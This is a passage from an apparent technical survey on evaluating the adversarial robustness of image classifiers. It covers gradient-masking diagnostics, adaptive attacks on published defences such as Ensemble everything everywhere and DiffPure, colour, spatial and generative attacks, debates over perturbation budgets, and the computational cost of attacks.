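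Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they can be easy to miss. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran the same set of attacks on 11 published CIFAR-10 defences. One of them, Feature Scatter, kept 71.5% accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack, and an unlimited attack reduced it to zero. The only hint of a problem in these results is that the black-box attack did half a point better than PGD, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. Doubling the budget gave a clearer sign, because accuracy under PGD fell by only six points, compared with at least 26 for nine of the other ten defences. Gomes's preprint is rough, but the attacks are standard and the gaps are large.

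A plot of the loss can show why a search fails. The evaluator picks a direction d₁ from the image x to a known adversarial example and a random direction d₂ perpendicular to it, then computes the loss at x + αd₁ + βd₂ over a grid of α and β. Spikes mean that the gradient at one point gives little information about the loss a short distance away. A smooth plot is weaker evidence because it covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

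### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the defence. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image:

1. Sample some points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
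2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one with two classes, "inside" and "edge". If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on the altered model, starting from the clean image, which belongs to the "inside" class.

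Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The evaluator also runs a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If random search succeeds nearly as often, the test was too easy.

The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. An attack that passes the test could still be too weak to break the original model, because that model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

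The test's edge points are random noise, so an attack that makes only smooth perturbations may be unable to reach the "edge" class. To test a transformed search fairly, the evaluator should instead sample the edge points from images that the map h can produce. Otherwise, a failed test could mean either that the search is poor or that the planted example lies outside the search space.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

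Zhang and colleagues used pixel attacks to break a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had designed without adversarial training. The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them all to full size. It adds noise to each copy before and after enlarging, along with small random shifts and changes of contrast and colour. A single network then processes the four copies together.

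The defence also takes predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. They attach a simple classifier to each of several layers and combine the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate by being overconfident.
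2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, keep the k-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

Here is an invented example with three layers and k = 2, in which an attack has fooled only the third layer.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
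| Mean of the layers | 3.3 | 2.3 | **4** |
| CrossMax | **0** | −2 | −4 |

The mean gives the wrong answer and CrossMax gives the right one. But if the attacker raises the third layer's score for "car" from 12 to 13, the CrossMax output doesn't change, so the gradient with respect to that score is zero. The result for "cat" also stays at 0 as long as two layers rank it first. At any step, the gradient depends on only a few of the nine scores, and those few can change from one step to the next.

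Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also noted that attacks on the model produced changes people could interpret, and proposed that a model for which this is true will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

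Two diagnostic tests cast doubt on those figures. The original attack passed the test with planted examples only 60% of the time, and the loss plot was covered in spikes. Holding the defence's random numbers constant removed most of the spikes but left a local minimum that could trap the search. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed the plot, though small spikes remained.

### How pixel attacks broke it

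Zhang and colleagues then improved ordinary PGD one step at a time. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that uses the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
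| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more random draws, adjusted step counts and a loss based on raw scores | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on both datasets. The attacker computes the whole attack on the altered copy and submits the finished images to the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that leaving a defence's real preprocessor out of the forward pass made some of their attacks fail. But attacking the altered copy works here, probably because the two models share every layer and differ only in how they combine the scores, so an image that fools most of the layers fools both models.

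A second attack used Auto-PGD with the same substitution and 100 random draws per step. It started with three times the permitted budget and reduced it in stages, so the search could find a promising direction before the limit tightened. This attack left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, and the two attacks together left 10.9% and 13.6%. With only 100 images, these percentages have a sampling error of about three points.

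None of this required a change of parameters, even though the paper that introduced the defence also introduced a transformed search, which represents an image as the sum of images at many resolutions. The attack also refutes the argument that the model is robust because its gradients produce recognisable images, since they do so while its robust accuracy is low. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also combined recognisable gradient images with low robust accuracy.

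### A bug in the first evaluation

The first version of this evaluation was wrong because each stage of its multi-stage attack kept the image within 8/255 of the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After k stages, the perturbation could be as large as k · 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the error and reported perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the 8/255 limit. A perturbation limit of 128/255 is enough to turn any image uniform grey.

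Fort concluded that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack stays within the budget. The corrected figures of 11% and 14% are consistent with this, but they are far below the 62% and 48% measured with AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort and now use two independent scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the finished images to disk, and the second loads them and evaluates them against the original defence and the original data. This check matters even more for a transformed search, which usually has no projection step to keep the image within the budget. The latent transfer attack of Shaar and colleagues, for instance, exceeded its stated pixel limit on many images.

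### A front end with a useless gradient

Masking can occur without randomness or an unusual voting rule. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of a classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate.

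On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end kept its clean accuracy of 91%. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced accuracy to 88%, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced it to 75%. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%. The front end barely changes the image, so the attacker can also ignore it and use the gradient of the classifier behind it. PGD with that gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

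Square Attack does not reliably reveal a weak defence when the defence is random. Boytsov and colleagues built a defence that picks one of three such models at random for every query. Its accuracy was 74% under Square Attack but 3% under PGD that skipped the front ends. In another version, they first adversarially trained the three classifiers at a small budget of 2/255. That ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%. Adversarial images computed without the front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

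Boytsov and colleagues don't explain why the front end's gradient is so poor. A function can be close to the identity and still have a very different slope, though. Take a single pixel value x between 0 and 1, and let the front end return

x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

The front end changes the value by at most a quarter of a level. Its derivative is 1 + 5cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and has the wrong sign for about 44% of values. BPDA with the identity replaces this derivative with 1, whereas changing to low-frequency variables would leave it in the gradient.

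### Smoothing the loss

BPDA needs a part of the defence that the attacker can replace. When the attacker can't find one, averaging the gradient over nearby images may work. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, attack a blurred version of the loss,

L̃(x) = E[L(x + η)], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

and estimate its gradient from m noisy copies of the current image:

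∇L̃(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇L(x + ηᵢ)

In the one-pixel example, a σ of 0.001 is enough to average the cosine away and bring the slope back to almost exactly 1.

EOT averages over the defence's random numbers at a single image, so it doesn't help against a deterministic defence. Smoothing averages over noisy copies of the image and works against both random and deterministic defences. Against a random defence, the attacker can combine the two by drawing several sets of random numbers for each noisy copy.

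Eustratiadis and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 with 100-step PGD. Smoothing the attack lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 30.7% for k-WTA, which uses a discontinuous activation function, and from 43.6% to 25.9% for Anti-Adversaries, which adds a layer in front of the classifier. Both of these defences are deterministic. For the four randomised defences, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 21 points. Both attacks take the same number of steps, but the smoothed attack computes m gradients at every step, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

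Loss smoothing is also the obvious alternative to a low-frequency search when the loss surface is rough. Both reduce noise in the gradient, but smoothing still lets the attacker use fine patterns, which a frequency mask removes even when they would help.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

Gradient masking can also occur in an undefended model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One, a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, kept 100% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, even when the attack could set every pixel to any value from black to white.

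The cause was rounding. For one image from a related model, the scores for the two classes were 49.2 and −48.6. Turning them into probabilities gives the wrong class about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero, and the correct class exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones:

(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

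As with thermometer encoding, a change of variables can't fix a zero gradient. Mahmood and colleagues got a nonzero gradient by changing the loss to the difference between the two raw scores. With no effective limit on the perturbation, the attack then reduced the ResNet-20's accuracy to zero.

At small budgets, though, the new loss made little difference on this model, leaving 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 compared with 100% under cross-entropy. The difference was larger on the same architecture trained with harder, ambiguous marks, where the new loss left 0% at 4/255 compared with 16.8%. An attack that fails with an unlimited budget is faulty, but the robust accuracy measured with it at a small budget can still be nearly right.

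### Compression as purification

Image compression is a case where the true gradient works and some accuracy remains. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) pass ImageNet photographs through neural networks that compress and reconstruct them before classification. Some of these networks learn only to reproduce the input closely. Others also learn to make the result look like a real photograph, inventing plausible detail where compression removed it. The paper's term for this property is realism.

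The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind one compression network of each kind, under ten-step PGD at 4/255. The attacks differ only in how they differentiate through that network.

| Gradient used | Hyperprior (low realism) | CRDR (high realism) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| True gradient | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| Identity, as in basic BPDA | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| A second network trained to imitate the compression | 1.0% | 47.6% |

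Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's true gradient with random numbers and found that the true gradient worked no better. BPDA with the trained imitation, however, breaks Hyperprior almost completely. The true gradient is much more useful against CRDR, where it works far better than either substitute. Taking the gradient from a version of CRDR with a different realism setting helped the attack only slightly, leaving 34.5%.

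Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the defence harder to attack, but these tests used only ten steps. Running the same attack for longer on a sample of 5,000 images removed nearly half of the apparent robustness. The rest looks fairly stable, as accuracy fell only from 20.8% after 100 steps to 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. Realism still seems to help after 400 steps, when CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy at the high-realism setting and 17% at the low one.

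Räber and colleagues argue that masking does not explain the remaining accuracy, partly because the attack left only 1.3% accuracy at 16/255. That isn't conclusive, because unlimited PGD broke Feature Scatter completely even though PGD at 8/255 missed many adversarial examples. CRDR's loss surface is also rough, varying about six times as much as the undefended classifier's on the slice they plotted.

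Their tests did not include loss smoothing or a search over the compression network's own latent code. Searching the latent code would be a natural use of reparameterisation, provided that decoded pictures pass through compression almost unchanged.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The next table sets out where a change of parameters fits. "Repair" means the simplest remedy that keeps the pixels as variables.

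| Why the pixel attack fails | Repair in pixel space | When to change the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The loss rounds to zero | Use raw scores in the loss | Never for this reason |
| A component close to the identity has a missing or misleading gradient | BPDA, or attack the classifier behind it | When no substitute gradient works |
| The rule for combining predictions hides progress | Replace it with the mean and transfer the images | Not needed in the known case |
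| The defence is random | EOT with enough draws | When many draws are too expensive and the useful gradient lies mainly in the chosen subspace |
| The loss surface is rough | Loss smoothing, more steps and restarts | As an alternative, if smoothing fails |
| The defence projects images onto a generator's range through a long loop | BPDA, or the exact gradient if it is stable | When the defence returns the generator's pictures almost unchanged |
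| The attacker can only query the model | Change blocks of pixels together | When the subspace holds more than its share of the gradient |
| The attacker has only a substitute model | Average over random transformations and several substitutes | When the models agree mainly on the patterns that the new variables keep |
| The budget contains few adversarial examples | None | Only with a different budget, which changes the claim under test |

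The strongest white-box case for new variables is the projection defence, as in the latent search that broke Defense-GAN.

### Crediting the new variables

AutoAttack leaves the Ensemble everything everywhere defence with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a pixel attack that uses the mean in place of CrossMax and 100 random draws per step leaves 11%. If an attack through low-frequency coefficients made the same two changes and also left 11%, the low frequencies would account for none of the 51-point difference from AutoAttack. Comparing that attack only with AutoAttack would make them seem to account for all of it.

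A fair comparison gives the pixel search every improvement that the transformed search has:

- Both searches use the same loss, the same repaired gradient and the same number of random draws.
- An independent script checks every finished image against the same budget and the same definition of success.
- Both searches get the same number of gradient computations, and enough of them that accuracy stops falling.
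- If the new variables are coefficients of an orthonormal basis, a run with the complete basis and the same optimiser shows how much of the gain comes from Adam or sign steps.
- If the attacker drops some coefficients, a run that keeps equally many from elsewhere in the spectrum shows whether the choice of frequencies matters or only their number.

Sharma and colleagues ran the last of these controls. Kassis and colleagues did not run a matching pixel search for their filter attack.

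## When does a successful attack refute the defence's claim?

A robustness claim combines an accuracy with a budget, for example 60% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attack refutes this claim if it finds adversarial examples within 8/255 for clearly more than 40% of the test images, counting those the model already gets wrong. If the attack's images lie outside the budget, the claim may still be true even if accuracy falls to zero, and the result shows only that the claim is too narrow. In both cases, papers often say that the attack "breaks" the defence.

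A claim of 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 images allows for 400 errors, so a single adversarial example doesn't contradict it. One example is enough only when the defender claims that a particular image is safe from every perturbation within the budget.

### A brightness change of 40 levels

Suppose every pixel value in a photograph of a cat is multiplied by 1.2, so that the brightest value rises by 40 levels, from 200 to 240. Suppose also that a defended model now labels the cat a dog, and that the LPIPS distance between the two pictures is 0.03, within the limit of 0.05 that Kassis and colleagues set for their filter attack. The altered picture would count against a claim of robustness within that LPIPS limit, but not against a claim at 8/255, because its largest change is five times that budget.

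The claim does cover brightening by a factor of up to 1.04, which changes no value in this photograph by more than 8 levels. The evaluator can test that factor, or cap the original change at 8 levels, so that every value above 40 rises by exactly 8. If the model still labels either picture a dog, that picture counts against the claim.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) explains that people overlook such large changes because a uniform change preserves the relations between pixels, such as edges and shading. Independent changes of the same size would look like heavy noise.

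They also prove that combining the two kinds of change lets the attacker produce images that neither can produce alone. If the attacker can scale the brightness by up to 20% and then add noise of up to 8 levels per value, two neighbouring pixels that both start at 200 can end at 248 and 232. Noise alone can't move either pixel that far, and scaling alone gives both the same new value.

### Searching over colours

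In Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, the search variables describe a function from old colours to new ones. The attacker places a grid of points in the three-dimensional space of colours, optimises the new colour for each point, and interpolates for the colours in between. All pixels of one colour therefore get the same new colour, wherever they are in the picture.

Clipping limits how far each colour can move, and a penalty encourages similar colours to move in similar directions. Laidlaw and Feizi prefer to measure these movements in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and where equal distances look like roughly equal changes. When they used red, green and blue values instead, the attack left noticeable bright green patches on their example picture.

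*ColorFool* (2019) describes an attack that allows colour changes of any size, as long as they stay within a natural range for each kind of object. The attack preserves the colours of regions where viewers are sensitive to changes, such as a person in the picture.

ReColorAdv alone reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.0% accuracy. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained classifier to 3.6% and one trained with TRADES to 5.7%. Laidlaw and Feizi reasonably present these results as evidence that defences built for pixel noise are fragile. However, the combined attacks allow changes beyond pixel noise, so the results don't refute those defences' ℓ∞ figures.

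### Searching over positions

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, leave the colours alone and move the pixels. For each pixel of the new image, two variables give the horizontal and vertical distance to the place in the original where it gets its value. If that place falls between pixels, the attack interpolates from the four nearest ones. This set of displacements is called a flow field. The attacker minimises

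L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

where f is the flow field and L_adv is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen class. L_flow adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, so it favours smooth distortions.

Small displacements can cause large pixel changes. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 20, 20, 220, 220, and the second pixel takes its value from a point 0.3 pixels to its right. Its new value is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 220 = 80, a change of 60 levels.

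Xiao and colleagues showed people an original image and its attacked version side by side for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. Over 2,740 judgements, people chose the attacked image 47% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the expected rate would be 50%. The shortfall is about three standard errors, so people could tell the difference slightly more often than chance. But the attack was on an undefended ImageNet network, and fooling a defended model may take larger distortions.

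The smoothness penalty in flow attacks also does not reliably produce smooth distortions. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the penalty's weight, these attacks tend to shuffle pixels within small regions instead of reshaping the object.

Xiao and colleagues' attack succeeded 49% of the time against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 trained with PGD, compared with 21% for Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack at 8/255. Against a larger network, the rates were 32% and 14%. The paper doesn't make clear whether they computed the adversarial images on the defended networks. They probably used undefended ones, because direct pixel attacks on PGD-trained networks succeed far more often at this budget than the pixel attack did here. If so, the experiment compares how well the two attacks transfer, and direct attacks would succeed more often.

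### Attacks that the trainer did not foresee

A model's trainer has to choose which changes to the input to train against, so benchmarks of unforeseen attacks, such as ImageNet-UA, test models on other changes. In some of these attacks, the attacker optimises the pattern of simulated snow or fog over a photograph.

Jordan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on CIFAR-10. They trained copies of a ResNet-32 against different attacks and then ran every attack on every copy. Noise could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, and a flow field could move each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels in each direction. The combined attack optimised the noise and the flow field together. The table shows each copy's accuracy under each attack.

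| Trained against | No attack | Noise | Flow | Noise and flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 81.3% | 38.1% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Flow | 83.6% | 0.4% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Noise and flow | 82.1% | 36.7% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

Training against noise gave limited protection against flow, and training against flow gave almost none against noise. Even the copy trained on the combined attack had low accuracy under that attack.

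Rotations and shifts reduced accuracy less. The noise-trained copy kept 58.9% accuracy when the attacker could rotate the image by up to 7.5 degrees and shift it by up to 3.2 pixels. These attacks give the attacker only a few variables to adjust, far fewer than an attack that displaces each pixel separately.

Combining small changes can also make an attack less visible, at least as measured by LPIPS. On the copy trained against both, noise of up to 8 levels reduced accuracy to 36.1%, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.0028. Adding displacements of up to 0.4 pixels lowered accuracy to 22.8% and the distance to 0.0026. The combined attack is still outside a claim of robustness at 8/255, even though its images are closer to the originals by this measure.

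In another test on the noise-trained copy, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and searched for misclassified images with the smallest LPIPS distance. Searching over noise and flow together found images about a third closer than searching over noise alone, though both searches always succeeded. Unlimited noise can already produce any image, so the flow variables improved the search without adding new images to it.

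### Training against noise and displacement together

A smoothness penalty puts no fixed limit on a spatial attack, which makes defences hard to compare. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, set a limit by letting each pixel move at most ε_ω. They set ε_ω to 1% of the image's width, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, to balance visual quality against attack strength.

Their attack adapts PGD's sign step to pairs of numbers. Zhang and Wang keep the direction of each displacement's gradient (u, v) and set its length to one:

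(u, v) / √(u² + v²)

After each step, the attack shortens any displacement that exceeds the cap. The joint attack produces the image T(x, ω) + δ, where T moves the pixels according to the flow field ω and δ is the usual noise. Each step first updates ω, then recomputes the image and updates δ. Training with a version that updated both from one gradient computation produced much weaker defences.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step attacks, with budgets of 8/255 for noise and 0.3 pixels for displacement. "One-step" means that the attack used in training took a single step.

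| Trained against | No attack | Noise | Displacement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Displacement | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Both, one-step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

The noise-trained model does much better here than in Jordan and colleagues' test, keeping 45.6% accuracy while an undefended model keeps almost none. The cap on displacement is about a fifth as large, the network is larger, and the attack runs for 20 steps instead of at least 100. All three differences probably favour the defence.

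The one-step model's figures are the least reliable, although they make it look the best. When Zhang and Wang ran PGD on it for 100 steps instead of 20, its accuracy under noise fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. Its 53.1% accuracy under the joint attack is probably too high as well, since they don't report a longer version of that attack. Adding the noise before moving the pixels, instead of after, reduced the model's accuracy to 48.5%.

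The multi-step results are more believable. Training against both changes raised accuracy under the joint attack from 11.6% to 29.6% but lowered clean accuracy by nine points. Zhang and Wang's training method also differs from the noise-only method in other ways, such as smoothing the training labels, so the displacements may not account for all of the gain.

### Generated images without an original

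Some attacks generate an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines an unconstrained adversarial example as an image that the classifier labels differently from a perfect human judge. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the human one, and no distance budget applies.

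Their method starts from the observation that classifiers often rely on context. One that associates sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion to draw pictures of one class that include features of another:

1. Choose a true class, such as tiger, and an adversarial class, such as toilet paper.
2. Begin with random noise, and at each denoising step steer the picture towards the true class.
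3. Also steer it towards a prompt that names both classes, with a weight μ.
4. In the later steps, add the gradient of a classifier for the adversarial class, computed from several transformed copies of the picture. The copies weaken the usual pixel-level perturbation and favour visible features.
5. If the finished picture doesn't get the adversarial label, increase the steering and try again.

For its main untargeted results, the attack picks the adversarial class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. Images computed with a ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.3% of the time and two adversarially trained networks 65.3% and 66.8% of the time. PGD images from the same ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained networks only 4.9% and 8.1% of the time. Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection, but those two networks date from 2018, so the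 result may not hold for newer defences.

Collins and colleagues should also have measured the error on pictures generated without an attack. The two networks misclassified 3.0% and 5.8% of real photographs, but generated pictures may be harder to classify even when nothing is attacking the network. A simpler method, which adds only the classifier's gradient and aims at a random class, barely changes the generator's output, yet its pictures still fooled the same two networks about a third of the time.

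### Does the true label still hold?

The steering can change what the picture shows. At high values of μ, some of NatADiff's pictures contained both classes and others showed only the adversarial one. If the prompt asked for a tiger but the picture shows toilet paper, a classifier that labels it "toilet paper" is correct, yet an automatic count would record a successful attack. In tests with random target classes, raising μ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased average success from 56.8% to 69.5%, and some of that increase may come from such pictures.

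Collins and colleagues therefore kept μ at 0.2 and showed 22 people 60 randomly selected pictures. Participants saw the true class 91% of the time, the adversarial class 7% of the time and neither 2% of the time. The attack fooled one of the adversarially trained networks on 65.3% of pictures. Even if people would not have seen the true class in 9% of all the pictures in that test, and every one of those had been counted as a success, the attack would still have fooled the network on about 62% of the valid pictures.

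The check has two gaps. It used only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people often can't tell ImageNet's finer categories apart. But the attack often chooses a similar class, such as another dog breed, which is when a generator is most likely to draw the wrong thing. The percentages for the three answers also add up to 100%, so participants apparently couldn't report that a picture contained both classes.

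Spatial and colour attacks also need a check that the altered image still fits its original label. Xiao and colleagues asked which image looked more realistic, but a realistic image can still have the wrong label. For example, changing a lemon from yellow to green can look natural but make the fruit look like a lime.

### Is it fair to change the budget?

Defenders of ℓp budgets can point out that anyone can check whether a change is within budget by subtracting two images, and that two defences tested at 8/255 have faced the same set of permitted changes. An evaluator who can choose a new budget after seeing the defence can always defeat it, because every useful classifier fails under some change. Jordan and colleagues favour a perceptual budget, but they also insist on stating a limit, because without a limit an attacker could replace the image with a different one.

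The usual reply is that an exact limit can describe the wrong set of images. Shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, although it looks the same to a person. Researchers adopted ℓ∞ limits as a stand-in for changes that people don't notice, but a model can learn to resist changes within those limits and still be fooled by others that people don't notice. Pixel norms also aren't the only exact limits. Anyone with the flow field can check Zhang and Wang's cap on displacement as easily as a pixel norm.

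The case against norm bounds is strongest for deployed systems. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter can recolour it, warp it or generate a new one. The picture only has to keep its content, which the attacker can check by looking at it before sending it. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't estimate how often that person will succeed.

But this argument supports testing more budgets rather than dropping them. If an attack has no limit and nobody checks the labels, its success rate can count images that no longer match their labels as classifier errors. A limit on perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, helps, but LPIPS is computed with a neural network, which an attacker can also exploit. A defender can't prepare for every change, so failure on one of them shows little unless other models face the same test.

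The defender is right that a result outside the claimed budget shouldn't replace the robust accuracy reported at 8/255. It should be reported separately alongside that figure, with its own budget and an undefended model for comparison. In Zhang and Wang's test, the noise-trained model had 45.6% accuracy under displacement, while the undefended model had 0.1%, so training against noise had also given substantial protection against a change it was never designed for. Without that comparison, the noise-trained model's drop from 85.7% clean accuracy could look like a failure.

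## How much computation do these attacks need?

The latent search on Defense-GAN ran 50,000 gradient steps per image in under a minute. An attack on a diffusion purifier can take an hour and a half for 100 steps. A simple formula explains most of the difference:

cost per image = R · S · [ c_h + k · (c_g + c_f) ]

R is the number of restarts, S the number of steps per restart, and k the number of random draws averaged at each step. The other three terms are the computation needed for a forward and backward pass through the map that turns the search variables into an image (c_h), the defence's preprocessing (c_g) and the classifier (c_f).

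Each step computes the map only once, because all k draws use the same image. In Kassis and colleagues' filter attack on DiffPure, each CIFAR-10 step runs the filters and the LPIPS network once, but it purifies 128 copies of the image with 100 runs of the diffusion network each, or 12,800 runs in total. Changing the variables therefore adds almost no computation to a step, though the search may need more steps.

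A change of variables can also greatly reduce the computation an attack needs, if it means the attack doesn't have to run the defence. With its original settings, Defense-GAN takes 200 descent steps from each of 10 starting points, so one projection needs 2,000 passes through the generator. Running the projection at each of 50,000 attack steps would take 100 million passes. The latent search needs only 50,000 because it skips the projection, on the assumption that projecting would not change its images.

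### Network runs per image

The table applies the formula to published settings. The last column counts forward runs of any network, including decoders and denoisers. These counts are upper limits because many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. The networks also differ greatly in size, so equal counts can mean very different amounts of computation.

| Attack and target | Settings | Gradient computations | Forward network runs |
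|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ordinary classifier | 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| AutoAttack, ordinary classifier | 100 steps for each of 19 searches, then 5,000 queries | 1,900 | 6,900 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ordinary classifier | 20 rounds of 10,000 steps | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Latent search, Defense-GAN | 50,000 steps | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Latent transfer attack, substitute classifier | 150 steps, 4 draws | 600 | 750 |
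| PGD, Ensemble everything everywhere | 400 steps, 100 draws | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Auto-PGD, Ensemble everything everywhere | 1,000 steps, 100 draws | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter attack, TARO-2-AA | 100 steps, 20 draws | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| Pixel attack, DiffPure with a vote over 128 copies | 100 steps, 128 draws | 12,800 | 1.3 million |

The tanh formula in Carlini and Wagner's attack adds almost no computation. The attack is slow because it runs a full search at each of 20 weights for the misclassification term. PGD uses a fixed perturbation budget and needs no such weight. An attacker can find the smallest budget that works by running PGD at ten budgets chosen by binary search, which takes 1,000 gradient computations in total. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses 200 times as many, although it might also have worked with fewer steps.

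The filter attack on TARO-2-AA computes a twentieth as many gradients as the PGD attack on Ensemble everything everywhere. However, it needs three times as many network runs, because the purifier has 20 steps and each step takes three runs.

The latent transfer attack of Shaar and colleagues needs little computation because the search does not use the target's defence. Attacking DiffPure this way takes no more computation than attacking an undefended model, and the attacker can submit the same image to any number of targets.

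After a point, extra steps barely strengthen the attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised their Auto-PGD attack from 100 steps to 1,000, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.0% to 15.9% on CIFAR-100. With 100 test images, that is a difference of one or two images. In a test on 32 images, using more than 100 draws did not consistently improve the attack either.

### Memory and checkpointing

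Without checkpointing, an attacker who differentiates through DiffPure has to store the activations (every layer's intermediate results) of 100 network runs at once.

Kassis and colleagues used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU) with 40 GB of memory. Even with checkpointing, which keeps the activations of only one purifier step at a time, the GPU could hold at most 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image or 8 of an ImageNet image. If activations filled most of that memory, one network run took about 0.3 GB per CIFAR-10 copy and 5 GB per ImageNet copy. Keeping the activations from all 100 runs would then take about 30 GB for one CIFAR-10 copy and 300 GB for ten.

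The images that checkpointing stores between steps take little memory by comparison. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 four-byte values, so 100 images take about 1.2 MB.

Checkpointing requires one more forward run. An attacker doesn't need gradients for the network's weights, so the backward run takes about as much computation as a forward one. An ordinary gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two forward runs, and a checkpointed one about as much as three, or 50% more. The timings in the next table are roughly consistent with this, with an attack step taking between 2 and 3.2 times as long as purification alone.

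To make sure each recomputed step matches the original, Kassis and colleagues store a random seed to regenerate the noise and check each recomputed image against the stored one. They found that the GPU's software could use a different convolution routine during recomputation. The resulting gradient error was less than one part in 10,000, and it disappeared when they forced the software to use the same routine both times.

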